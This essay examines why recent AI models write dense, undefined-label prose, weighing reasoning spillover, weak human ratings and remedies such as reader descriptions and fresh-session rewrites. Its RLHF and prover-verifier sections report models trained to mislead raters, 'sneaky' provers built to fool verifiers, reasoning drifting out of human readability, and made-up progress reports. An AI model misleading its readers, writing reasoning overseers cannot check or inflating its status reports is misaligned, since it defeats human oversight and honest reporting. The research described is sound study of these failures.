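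The system card adds that the model typically returned to more normal language shortly before it used a tool or answered a person. This counts against the simplest version of the spillover theory, because a model that changes its style at the right moment must have learned some difference between notes for itself and text for others. Also, only a few environments were involved, and nobody knows how much they influenced the rest of Fable's writing.

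But a model can return to normal grammar and still use its private vocabulary. Fable once wrote "The morning's slim-scan fix cured the scan hang", which is grammatical, but nobody has told the reader what a slim scan is. The user who reported this sentence and the "latent-drift" one thinks that Fable invents codenames while it reasons and then uses them in its reports. Switching style just before the answer wouldn't fix this, because the codenames would still be undefined.

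Spillover could work in two ways. The reasoning may affect the answer because it is in the context when the model writes. Or training on large amounts of dense reasoning may have changed how the model writes, so that its answers would be dense even if it hadn't reasoned first. Deleting the reasoning before the model writes its answer would fix the first problem but not the second.

Ronacher tried something close to this with the malformed tool requests. When he removed the model's earlier reasoning from the session, the failure rate fell by half, so that reasoning was evidently part of the cause in that session, but not all of it. It is unknown whether prose would behave the same way. Users also find Claudish in first replies, after the model has done little or no work, which suggests that at least some of the habit comes from training.

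Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning usually makes models' reasoning unreadable. Those who think it does cite DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose reasoning mixed languages and repeated itself, and versions of o3 from before its safety training, which had begun to use ordinary words with new meanings. To make R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and penalties for mixing languages.

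Their opponents reply that o3 is an exception. The reasoning of Gemini, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models is much closer to ordinary English, even though some of these models are more capable than o3. The first group suspects that developers trained these models to reason readably, and they may be right. But if readable reasoning always counts as a sign of hidden training, the theory seems hard to disprove.

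If reasoning drifts away from ordinary language by default, spillover could explain why several companies' models write densely. If the drift depends on details of each company's training, as the opponents believe, Claude's style and GPT-5.5's need separate explanations, each specific to the company that trained the model.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that changes only whether the grader sees the context. Comparing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 can't isolate the effect of the grader seeing it, because Anthropic may have changed the tasks, the graders, the length of the sessions and much else. The length-penalty experiment used single sentences, with no earlier conversation for a grader to see.

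The experiment wouldn't need a frontier model. Researchers could make four copies of one open model and train them all to report on the same recorded sessions. The grader would see the full session for two copies, and only the report and some background for the other two. In each pair, one copy would be penalized for length. People who had never seen the sessions would then answer questions about the reports.

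Based on the reward formulas, the copy with a full-context grader and a length penalty should stop defining its terms. With the same grader and no penalty, a copy should keep roughly the habits it started with. Both copies whose graders lack the context should define their terms, though the one with the penalty should drop definitions that add less to its grade than the penalty takes away. If the copy with a full-context grader and no penalty also stopped defining its terms, the formulas would be missing something, perhaps a tendency to reuse labels from the session.

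A grader that hasn't seen the session can't tell a true report from a clear but false one. The researchers would have to write questions and correct answers from the record in advance, then have a separate program check the grader's answers. They should also run a version with a human grader who lacks the context. If reports that passed with a model as grader still confused people, that would support Kernion's claim that the models learned to write for AI readers. If people understood them just as well, the missing context would matter more than the kind of reader.

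Anthropic could answer part of the question without training another model. It knows what its graders could see when it trained Opus 4.6 and each later model, and it could publish how often they could see the whole session.

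## What can human ratings teach a model about its readers?

Developers have trained chat models on human ratings for years, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These ratings may teach a model little about readers who lack the context, because raters have usually read the conversation and often don't read the answers closely. That may make the ratings a weak check on a model that has learned to write for other models, even though people can tell when they don't understand something.

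### From choices to rewards

A rater first reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and chooses the better one. The developer then uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a number *r*. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that get high numbers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the usual formula linking the numbers to the choices:

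$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If both answers have the same reward, the predicted chance is 50 percent. Solving for the difference gives

$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the share of raters who choose A. If 55 percent choose the clearer text, it gets a lead of only about 0.2. If 90 percent do, its lead is about 2.2, eleven times as large.

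The table adds two real cases from 2,500 comparisons that Bharadwaj and colleagues sampled from the training data of several reward models. The last column shows how many comparisons a developer would need for the usual 80 percent chance of distinguishing the preference from a coin toss.

| What raters choose | Share | Reward gap | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer with jargon over one without (real) | 54.4% | 0.18 | about 1,000 |
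| The clearer text (invented) | 55% | 0.20 | about 780 |
| A structured answer, such as a list, over an unstructured one (real) | 65.5% | 0.64 | about 80 |
| The clearer text (invented) | 90% | 2.20 | about 10 |

A lead of 0.2 can still be enough to teach a model clarity if two texts differ only in clarity, because reinforcement learning favours whichever scores higher. But most texts differ in other ways too. If the effects add up, an unclear answer with a list scores 0.44 higher than a clear one without a list (0.64 − 0.20), and about 61 percent of raters would choose it.

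A weak preference can also hide a serious problem for a few readers. Suppose one rater in ten can't follow the denser text and always chooses the clearer one, while the other nine understand both and choose at random. The clearer text then wins 55 percent of the time, and the reward model learns the same lead of 0.2 as it would if every rater mildly preferred the clearer text. For the clearer text to win 90 percent of the time this way, eight raters in ten would have to be unable to follow the denser one, which is unlikely if they have all just read the conversation.

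### What raters see

Raters normally read the user's question as well as the answers. Participants in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiments saw the question above the two answers. On Chatbot Arena, a site whose votes developers use as training data, users type a question and vote on the answers from two models. Someone who has just asked about "the flag" won't mind an answer that doesn't explain what the flag is.

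Human raters have an advantage over an AI grader that can read the whole session, because they usually haven't seen the model's files or private reasoning. A codename from there should confuse them as much as it would the user. Their ratings should therefore discourage a codename like "slim-scan fix" more than a phrase like "10, not 5", since the raters may have seen the 5 in the conversation.

Raters can only do this if they rate the kind of text in which codenames appear. Bharadwaj and colleagues used one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena for three of the five features they studied, and none of their tests went beyond a single exchange. A model answering "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" has no earlier drafts or long work session to refer to. A developer could collect ratings of long reports, but raters who hadn't watched the work would need time to check whether a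 report was true, and raters who had watched it would no longer be outside readers.

### How closely raters read

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how well raters know their own choices. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI answers and explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page secretly showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. Participants noticed 9 percent of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One person chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, that person praised its "specific and accurate information".

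The original choices may still have been careful. Someone can read both answers properly, choose for a good reason and then trust the page, and some explanations did match the original choice. A more worrying result is that participants agreed with the labels from earlier ratings only 56.1 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent.

Real raters may take less care than people in an experiment. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about a public French government site similar to Chatbot Arena, warns that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully.

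*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) estimates that ratings reach moderate reliability with three or four raters per item and good reliability with about nine. According to Wu, developers usually assume that one rating per pair is enough.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked, so raters may not have stable preferences. When they left out the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. People may be more consistent about whether they can follow a text than about whether it is harmful, but these results don't show that.

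Wu also measured how much bad labels weaken a reward model by reversing some of the labels before training. In a model with 86 million parameters, the preferred answer's average lead halved when 16 percent of labels were wrong. In one with 2 billion, it halved at 33 percent. A rater who clicks at random gets half the labels right, so the same damage would require about a third of raters to click at random for the smaller model and about two thirds for the larger.

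Which pairs were mislabeled mattered more than how many. Reversing the 30 percent of pairs that were the closest calls nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clearest 30 percent did much less harm. Raters who already know what the text is about will often find clarity a close call.

A developer might not notice any of this. Accuracy, the measure developers usually check, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels reversed. With half of them reversed, the labels contained no information, but the reward model still gave higher scores to longer answers. When Wu used it to pick the best of up to 64 answers, its picks were no better than random, but the scores it gave them kept rising with the number of answers.

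### Length, jargon and polish

*compar:IA* suggests that voters may favour answers that are long, confident or conversational, or that contain emojis, over equally informative alternatives. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared answers of deliberately different quality, and about 66 percent of their above-chance preference for the better answer was associated with its length. That need not be a bias, because the better answers also tended to be longer. The same people recognised quality better by comparing answers than by scoring them against experts' checklists, so comparisons are still useful.

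Jargon is closer to what users complain about. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model add jargon to answers while changing as little else as possible. For example, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" became a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people and four reward models judged each of 100 such pairs. The reward models disagreed with the majority of the people on more than half of the pairs, mostly by scoring the version with more jargon higher. The researchers also tested length, structure, flattery and vagueness. Across all five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

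A reward model can therefore push a language model towards jargon that raters don't want. In the training data, the answer with jargon won 54.4 percent of the time, perhaps because knowledgeable answers contain more technical terms. The reward models seem to have turned this weak association into a strong preference. Their disagreement with people about jargon fell by 17.1 percentage points after they were retrained on examples in which the answer with added jargon loses. This also suggests that the training data caused the preference. However, these results concern textbook jargon, not labels coined during a conversation.

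Raters' preference for long answers is harder to reconcile with Claudish, because it should make explanations too long, not too compressed. Developers know about this bias and try to correct it, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes earlier findings that such corrections often go too far. A developer who overcorrected could end up rewarding dense writing even though raters prefer long answers, but there is no evidence that this happened to Claude.

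In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, the blogger cmart (2026) doubts that millions of small choices by raters created Claude's style, because authors have competed for readers for centuries without making the written record sound like Claude. But readers choose whole books and articles, whereas raters choose between two short answers to the same question. A striking phrase may help an answer win one comparison but become tiresome when it appears in every reply.

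### When only the answer counts

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. They rewarded it only for correct answers, so human taste played no part in the reward. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually they were mostly unintelligible.

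In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the highly trained model as on those from a less trained version. Their accuracy dropped most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, which is where a person most needs to check.

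To restore clarity, the researchers had the model (the "prover") write for a much weaker one (the "verifier"), pretrained with about a thousandth of the computing power. In each round, they first trained the verifier to predict which solutions were correct, then trained the prover in two roles. They rewarded the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. The next verifier learned from these wrong solutions, so the sneaky prover had to find new ways to fool it.

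The training aims to produce a verifier that accepts all the helpful prover's correct solutions and that no sneaky prover can fool. After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they judged the original model's. But the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correct answers alone, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

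The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. When the verifier had a tenth of its usual computing power, the prover filled its solutions with empty repetition. A verifier as large as the prover gave high accuracy but poor legibility. The researchers can't rule out that other settings would have worked better, and the human ratings for the large verifier came from a pilot study they consider flawed. Still, the result fits Kernion's view that models trained to write for their equals become hard for people to read.

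*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoided the tax by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. On a test of 1,024 maths problems, the solver got 57.0 percent right and the translated solutions were right 56.9 percent of the time. A single prover that Kim and Lee trained by something close to the older method got 22.3 percent right. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to follow, so their result shows only that accuracy needn't suffer.

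In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, a contractor had the maths problem and the whole solution, so their method deals with confusing explanations, not missing context. Kim and Lee's version is closer to an outside reader's situation, because their verifier is given the problem and the translation but not the solver's original work. If the translator kept an undefined label from that work, the verifier would presumably rate the solution as less convincing.

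Both methods need known answers, which reports to a manager don't have. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that a person may misjudge even a prescribed check, so a text that passes a trained verifier may still mislead a human reader.

### When ratings reward persuasion

People can also approve of answers that are wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, and asked people whether the outputs were correct. The 35 readers had three minutes to judge each answer, although the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need a quarter of an hour to read. The 10 programmers had ten minutes to judge each program.

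After training, people approved of more outputs, but the models were hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with a reward model built for the task. With a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, it rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. For programs, where the reward depended on passing two simple tests, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent.

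The wrong programs also became harder to read. Their logic was more tangled, and they had fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that a reader can check one at a time. People gave up on understanding the programs and instead ran a few tests, which the programs often passed.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined that paper's code and found serious problems. The reward models never saw the stories. The software also cut the stories so short that the language model couldn't have worked out the answer in 86 to 88 percent of cases. Because the model had little chance to learn to answer correctly, it learned to give answers that sounded correct.

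They repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, this time with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they kept the newer model but again shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the model still didn't gain reward while losing accuracy. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn the task, but it doesn't fully explain the original result. They repeated only one of the three setups and none of the tests with people. They also accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers.

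Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that cutting long texts is common in such training. They had hidden the stories from the reward model to imitate a person who has no time to check a long source.

The programs may have become less readable simply because the software allowed only 384 tokens for each one. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the model wrote denser code to fit. If so, a length limit caused the compression, as with the dropped "that" in the linguists' experiment, and raters had little to do with it.

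The dispute also illustrates why ratings from people who haven't seen the context need a separate check for truth.

### Ratings were weak before the complaints began

Poor ratings alone can't explain why newer models would write worse. Wu's participants rated pairs from HH-RLHF, a collection of ratings that Anthropic published in 2022. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the collection's raters only 63 percent of the time. Raters of that period, like later ones, saw the conversation and judged short answers, yet users remember some models trained with such ratings as good writers.

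The explanation could still work if human ratings now make up a smaller part of training. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes such a shift. Earlier models learned nearly all of their behavior from text that people had written or judged. Reasoning models learn largely from tasks with checkable outcomes, and this training might no longer reward legible text, especially if developers do much more of it. The argument concerns models' private reasoning, but it applies equally to any prose that doesn't affect the score. It also fits Kernion's account that Anthropic concentrated more on mathematics and code after Opus 4.6.

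An invented example shows how a constant but weak preference could lose its effect. Suppose the clearer text scores 0.2 higher in human ratings, while the denser text scores 0.05 higher, on the same scale, on checked tasks with a small length penalty. The clearer text has the higher average score as long as people rate more than 20 percent of the training attempts. If their share falls from 30 to 10 percent, the denser text scores higher, even though the raters' preference is the same. If that preference were 2.2, the clearer text would score higher even if people rated only 3 percent.

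No developer seems to have published the real shares, so outsiders can't check whether any crossed such a threshold. There is also evidence against the simplest version of this idea. cmart finds that GPT-5, also a reasoning model, writes more normally than Claude. Kirchner and colleagues' model became wordier when it was rewarded only for correct answers, so checked tasks need some pressure for brevity to produce compression. Opus 5.5 improved at both code and prose.

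Alternatively, the ratings may have taught models enough for short chats, but people then began asking for reports on hours of work, a kind of writing raters had rarely judged. That could explain many of the undefined labels, but not the change in style, which also appears in first replies and short articles.

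## What repairs the problem, and what does that show about its cause?

Recent models can probably write for an outside reader, but often don't unless something makes them consider one. They change their writing considerably when a prompt describes the reader, and a coding agent solved far more tasks when a second model kept track of what its user wanted. This evidence is indirect, and nobody seems to have fixed the same reports in several ways and tested which versions people without the context could understand.

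Each remedy also tests the proposed causes. If describing the reader is enough to make a report clear, the model had the ability but wasn't using it. If that doesn't help, but a model that never saw the conversation writes a clear report, leakage from the context is the better explanation. If neither helps, the model may lack the ability.

| Remedy | How it works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the reader | The prompt says who will read the text and what they haven't seen | Measured for other kinds of writing; for reports, only Anthropic's advice and users' accounts |
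| Banning "mannered prose" | The prompt asks for literal statements instead of metaphors | Anthropic says it helps but gives no figures |
| ASD-STE100 | The prompt asks for the restricted English of aircraft manuals | Users' accounts |
| A fresh session | A model that hasn't seen the conversation rewrites the draft | No measurements for reports |
| The Claudish translator | A small model turns Claudish into direct English | A count of requests, but no test with readers |
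| ToM-SWE | A second model tracks what a coding agent's user wants | Measured for tasks solved and satisfaction, but not for clarity |

Developers can also change the training, as Anthropic did before Opus 5.5, but users have to work with the models they have.

### Describing the reader

In its guide to Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledges that after long jobs the model can write dense shorthand and include "references to thinking the user never saw". It offers developers a prompt instruction telling the model that the final summary is for someone who saw none of the work, and that the vocabulary it built up along the way is "yours, not theirs". The same instruction tells the model to begin with the outcome, write complete sentences and explain each file or setting it mentions. Another tells it to keep reports short by leaving out details that wouldn't affect what the reader does next, rather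 than by compressing sentences.

Anthropic says that the first instruction "mitigates" the problem, but gives no figures. It does report that a different instruction, which tells the model to check each progress claim against the record, nearly eliminated made-up status reports in its tests. The readability instruction combines a description of the reader with a ban on arrows, stacked hyphens and invented labels, so even if it worked perfectly, a developer couldn't tell whether the model had started to consider the reader or had only obeyed the ban.

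In experiments, describing the reader changes how models write. GPT-4o, for example, used fewer place names when writing for someone who had never been abroad. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects in academic writing, though they weren't always helpful. The researchers had models rewrite 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, under different instructions. They then counted the qualifications that the supplied text didn't support, such as a remark that the results don't establish a conclusion.

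Models added almost no such qualifications when asked to polish a paragraph, even when the prompt mentioned a leading conference. They added more when asked for a paragraph that would survive peer review, and the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. GPT-4o added more only when the prompt explicitly mentioned a reviewer's concerns. From GPT-5.5 on, mentioning peer review was enough, and the increase was largest for GPT-6 Astra. Newer GPT models therefore seem to adjust more for peer reviewers than older ones do.

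GPT-6 Astra added unsupported qualifications even when the prompt mentioned no reader. When asked only for a scientifically accurate paragraph, it added about 80 percent as many as it did for peer review, so the request for accuracy was enough to cause much of the effect.

AI and human readers also disagreed about the rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns. AI reviewers scored them higher and rated them clearer, but people in a small study found them harder to read and thought the papers' authors sounded less certain. The study is too small to show how most readers would react, but it somewhat supports the idea that AI graders reward text that people find difficult. It also shows that describing the reader has a risk, because a model that writes for an imagined critic may serve everyone else badly. The prompt should therefore say what the actual reader needs.

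Telling Claude in its standing instructions to explain results in plain English "won't always work", according to slhck.info. Such a request concerns wording, so a model could follow it and still write "the earlier figure was wrong" for someone who never saw the earlier figure. The site's author also says that Claude writes the second version of a document for readers of the first "unless carefully prompted", which suggests that a more specific prompt can help.

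In the SimpleToM experiments, a general instruction to consider everyone's mental state did little, but adding the model's own answer about what Mary knew to the prompt helped a lot. A user could similarly ask the model to list what the manager hasn't seen, then ask it to write the report using that list. This is untested for reports, but it would be a good test of the cause because the user wouldn't be giving the model any new information. A prompt that says "the reader runs a theatre and doesn't know what a hold is" is a weaker test because it identifies one of the missing definitions.

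Sometimes the model does need new information. Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable* uses "unknowns" to mean the gaps between what the user has supplied and what the work requires, which Claude fills with its best guess. If nobody tells the model that a report will go to a manager, it can only guess who will read it. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises users to think of Claude as a "brilliant but new employee" and to test a prompt on a colleague who knows little about the task. This asks users to do the reader modelling themselves, treating the model as a reader who lacks their context.

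### Rules about style

Other instructions are aimed at the sentences themselves. In its guide to Fable 5.1, Anthropic suggests a paragraph that defines mannered prose, gives two examples and explains why readers dislike it. It recommends putting this paragraph in a user message, if possible, rather than in the standing instructions. Anthropic says the single sentence "Please remove all mannered prose" also tends to work.

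*Write better with Claude Fable 5.1*, a tutorial from DAIR.AI Academy, applies the idea to an announcement to users of a budgeting app. In the draft, automatic imports will give their budget "a clearer runway", and manual entry is "a path you can continue to walk". The edited version says that imports can save time and adds, "You can still enter every expense by hand if you prefer." The tutorial argues that a definition works better than "be concise", which doesn't tell the model which phrases to remove. This seems plausible, especially since asking for concision could make compressed prose worse.

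ASD-STE100, or Simplified Technical English, is much stricter. It goes back to the late 1970s, when airlines needed maintenance manuals that mechanics with limited English could follow. ASD, the European aerospace and defence industry association, owns the standard, which has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words. The examples below come from *Frequently Asked Questions* by STEMG, the group that maintains the standard, and from two guides for technical writers: ClickHelp's *Simplified Technical English (STE)* and TechScribe's *ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English*.

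| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Give each word one meaning | "Fall" means to move down, never to decrease |
| Choose one word from a set of synonyms | "Start", never "begin" or "commence" |
| Give instructions as commands | "Install the component" |
| Put a condition before its result | "If hot oil touches your skin, injuries can occur" |
| Put no more than three nouns in a row | "Overhead panel battery section" is too long |
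| Use simple tenses | "We received the reports", not "We have received the reports" |
| Keep sentences short | At most 20 words in an instruction and 25 in a description |

Several of these rules target known features of Claudish. "Latent-drift API-shape wrinkle" has too many nouns in a row, and a writer who has called something "the report" can't switch to "the deliverable". But the rules can't tell a writer what the reader has missed. The invented report about the theatre's ticket website contained this sentence:

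> Nightly still needs the flag, so leave it on until Dana's batch clears.

A version that follows the main rules might be:

> The nightly job must have the flag. Do not set the flag to off before Dana's batch is complete.

The grammar is simpler, but the theatre manager still doesn't know what the flag is. A writer who knows what the labels mean could produce something more useful:

> The nightly sales report uses the old booking system. Do not stop this system before Dana completes the refunds.

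The standard does limit jargon by allowing specialist terms outside its dictionary only if they appear in sources such as official documents or company glossaries. Strictly applied, this rule would exclude a label that a model had just made up, although the model might wrongly treat it as an established term. STEMG also expects writers to know their subject well and address their readers' needs, and a model that has only memorised the rules may not address those needs.

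The evidence that this works on chatbots comes from users. Hassid (2026), in *How to deslop Claude in 2 words*, recommends the prompt "Use ASD-STE100" and says it fixes about 80 percent of chats. The newsletter compares answers side by side, and Hassid prefers those written with the prompt, but it reports no measurements. Hassid also finds the style bad for creative writing and too cold for LinkedIn posts. That fits STEMG's advice that the standard isn't meant for general-purpose writing, though many of its principles are useful elsewhere.

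Applying style rules to a report helps show whether readers struggled with dense sentences or missing context. If outside readers understand the report once it follows ASD-STE100, a standard for simplified technical English, the sentences were the main problem. If they can read every sentence but still don't know, for example, which system to leave on, the writer failed to account for what they hadn't seen.

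### Rewriting without the conversation

A user can also paste the draft into a new session and ask for a clearer version. The new session doesn't contain the files, withdrawn figures or private reasoning, so only the draft's contents can leak. Anthropic recommends something similar, but only for checking whether work meets its specification. It says separate agents with a fresh context tend to do better than a model that criticises itself, but gives no figures. Other ways of reducing the context's influence have had uneven results. Decoys hid a secret word for some models but not others, and omitting a model's earlier replies fixed some failures and caused new ones.

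The main limit is that a fresh session can't supply facts that the draft omits. Given the sentence about Dana's batch, it might produce this:

> The nightly build still needs the feature flag. Please leave it on until Dana's batch job has finished.

This example is invented, but the guess is natural because programmers use "nightly build" for a version of a program that a computer assembles overnight. The sentence is clear but wrong. The original meant a sales report and some refunds, so the manager would now look for a batch job that doesn't exist. The draft was at least obscure enough to make someone ask what it meant. A fresh session may also understand "gateway" and "replay" and leave them in, misjudging the manager's knowledge just as the first model did.

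A better procedure is to ask the fresh session to list everything it can't follow, then have the original session explain those items. The original session has the context to explain what the flag is and only needs to be told that the reader doesn't know. This procedure would still miss terms that confuse people but not models, and nobody seems to have measured how well it works.

A clearer rewrite from a fresh session doesn't prove that leakage caused the problem, because a second draft may be better than the first. For a fair comparison, the original model should also rewrite its draft with the whole conversation in its context. The fresh session should get the facts in plain words, without the original session's labels, since otherwise it may fail only because it doesn't know them. If the fresh session writes the clearer report, leakage is the more likely cause. If the original model does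 just as well after reading a description of the manager, the context wasn't preventing it from writing clearly.

Rewriting can also change what a text claims. In Liao and colleagues' main experiment, models saw only one paragraph of a paper and had to make it hold up under review. GPT-6 Astra retracted 7.9 percent of the original claims, and retracted at least one claim in about 40 percent of the paragraphs that analysed results. In a separate experiment, models reviewed a paragraph and then revised it to answer their own criticism. After one round, GPT-6 Astra had retracted 25.3 percent of the claims and Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2 percent.

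Many of these retractions were improvements. Two PhD students compared GPT-6 Astra's rewrites with the full papers and found that it had mostly withdrawn overstated claims or explanations. However, most of the added qualifications they checked were of no use to a careful reader. Someone who wanted only clearer wording might not notice either kind of change. It is probably safest to ask models only to polish, because they retracted almost nothing when given that request.

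An ordinary rewrite may not make the text easier to read, either. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026), models' rewrites of human texts were about 3 percent shorter than the originals, but their predicted reading time per word was about 1.6 percent higher. Both differences are small, and the reading times were predicted, not measured. Simplifying scientific writing can also make it less precise. For *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, experts edited the model's versions to preserve the meaning.

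### The Claudish translator

In *Compile by Training*, Deng, Nie and Shieber (2026) explain how they built the University of Waterloo's translator, which automates the rewriting. They wrote a description of the task of turning Claudish into direct English, removing redundant contrasts and structural metaphors but keeping the meaning. Larger models used this description to produce pairs of example texts, which the researchers used to train a small add-on for a 0.6-billion-parameter model that can run on a user's own computer. A second add-on translates ordinary English into Claudish.

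The website completed 100,747 translations between 22 August and 2 September 2026, so many people were interested in it. Deng and colleagues tested their general method on other tasks, where a GPT-5.5 judge rated 83.6 percent of the outputs correct. They reported no such test of the translator and left systematic user studies to future work. They also warn that the training examples may contain the larger models' errors. In the public version of their system, these models were GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, and users complain that GPT-5.5 uses undefined labels too.

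The translator comes with a dictionary of common expressions that Deng had been collecting, according to the University of Waterloo. The dictionary can explain "load-bearing", because Claude uses the word in roughly the same way with everyone, but not "the hold fix", which means something only in one session. A passage that the translator makes clear was probably dense or full of unfamiliar but established terms, while one that remains obscure probably depends on something the reader never saw.

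### A second model that tracks the user

*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a partner agent whose only job is to understand the user. When the coding agent is unsure what the user wants, it sends the partner a question and a record of the current session. The partner searches its notes on earlier sessions and replies with suggestions, such as which testing tool the user prefers. After each session, the partner updates a profile of the user's habits and preferences.

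To test this, the researchers made 15 profiles from 453 real sessions and had GPT-5 play users with those profiles. The simulated users gave vague requests for 500 programming tasks, and the agents could ask them questions and consult their past sessions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding agent, the partner raised the share of tasks solved from 18.1 to 59.7 percent and the simulated users' satisfaction from 2.57 to 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. On another set of tasks, with vague requests but no history to consult, the share solved rose from 51.9 to 63.4 percent.

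With each of three models, an agent that could search the past sessions itself did worse than one with a partner, so access to the history wasn't enough. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, searching lowered the share of tasks solved from 18.7 to 14.4 percent. In a preliminary test on 100 tasks, a single Claude Sonnet 4 agent that did both jobs solved only 27 percent.

The partner in the best version was also Claude Sonnet 4, so the same model could work out what a user wanted when that was its only job, but did much worse when it also had to write the code. This is good evidence that models can have an ability and fail to use it. The researchers think the combined context was too complex for one agent to manage, which would also be a problem for an agent that writes a report after hours of work. It might help to give the report to a separate model that has the facts and whose only task is to write it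 for the reader, even if both models are identical.

Even a weak partner helped. When the partner was GPT-5 nano, a very small model, the agent solved 38 of 100 sampled tasks, and the partner added two cents to the cost of each session. The partner based on Claude Sonnet 4 added 17 cents, about 16 percent of the usual cost of a session.

Seventeen professional developers also used the system in their own work for three weeks. They accepted 74 percent of its 174 suggestions and another 12 percent with changes. There was no comparison group, so the study can't show that the developers got more done.

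Users can also be more satisfied with a failed task when the agent understands them better. With the partner, the share of cases in which the agent failed but the simulated user was highly satisfied rose from 8.8 to 21.5 percent. Zhou and colleagues read 44 of these cases and concluded that the users were rewarding careful work and good communication, and that the agent hadn't misled them. A real supervisor would still need to check separately whether the agent succeeded.

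None of these results shows that an outside reader would understand the agent's reports. The partner learned what users wanted, such as a small edit or a particular test, but not which terms they knew. It also learned mainly from past sessions, which don't exist for a manager who has never used the tool.
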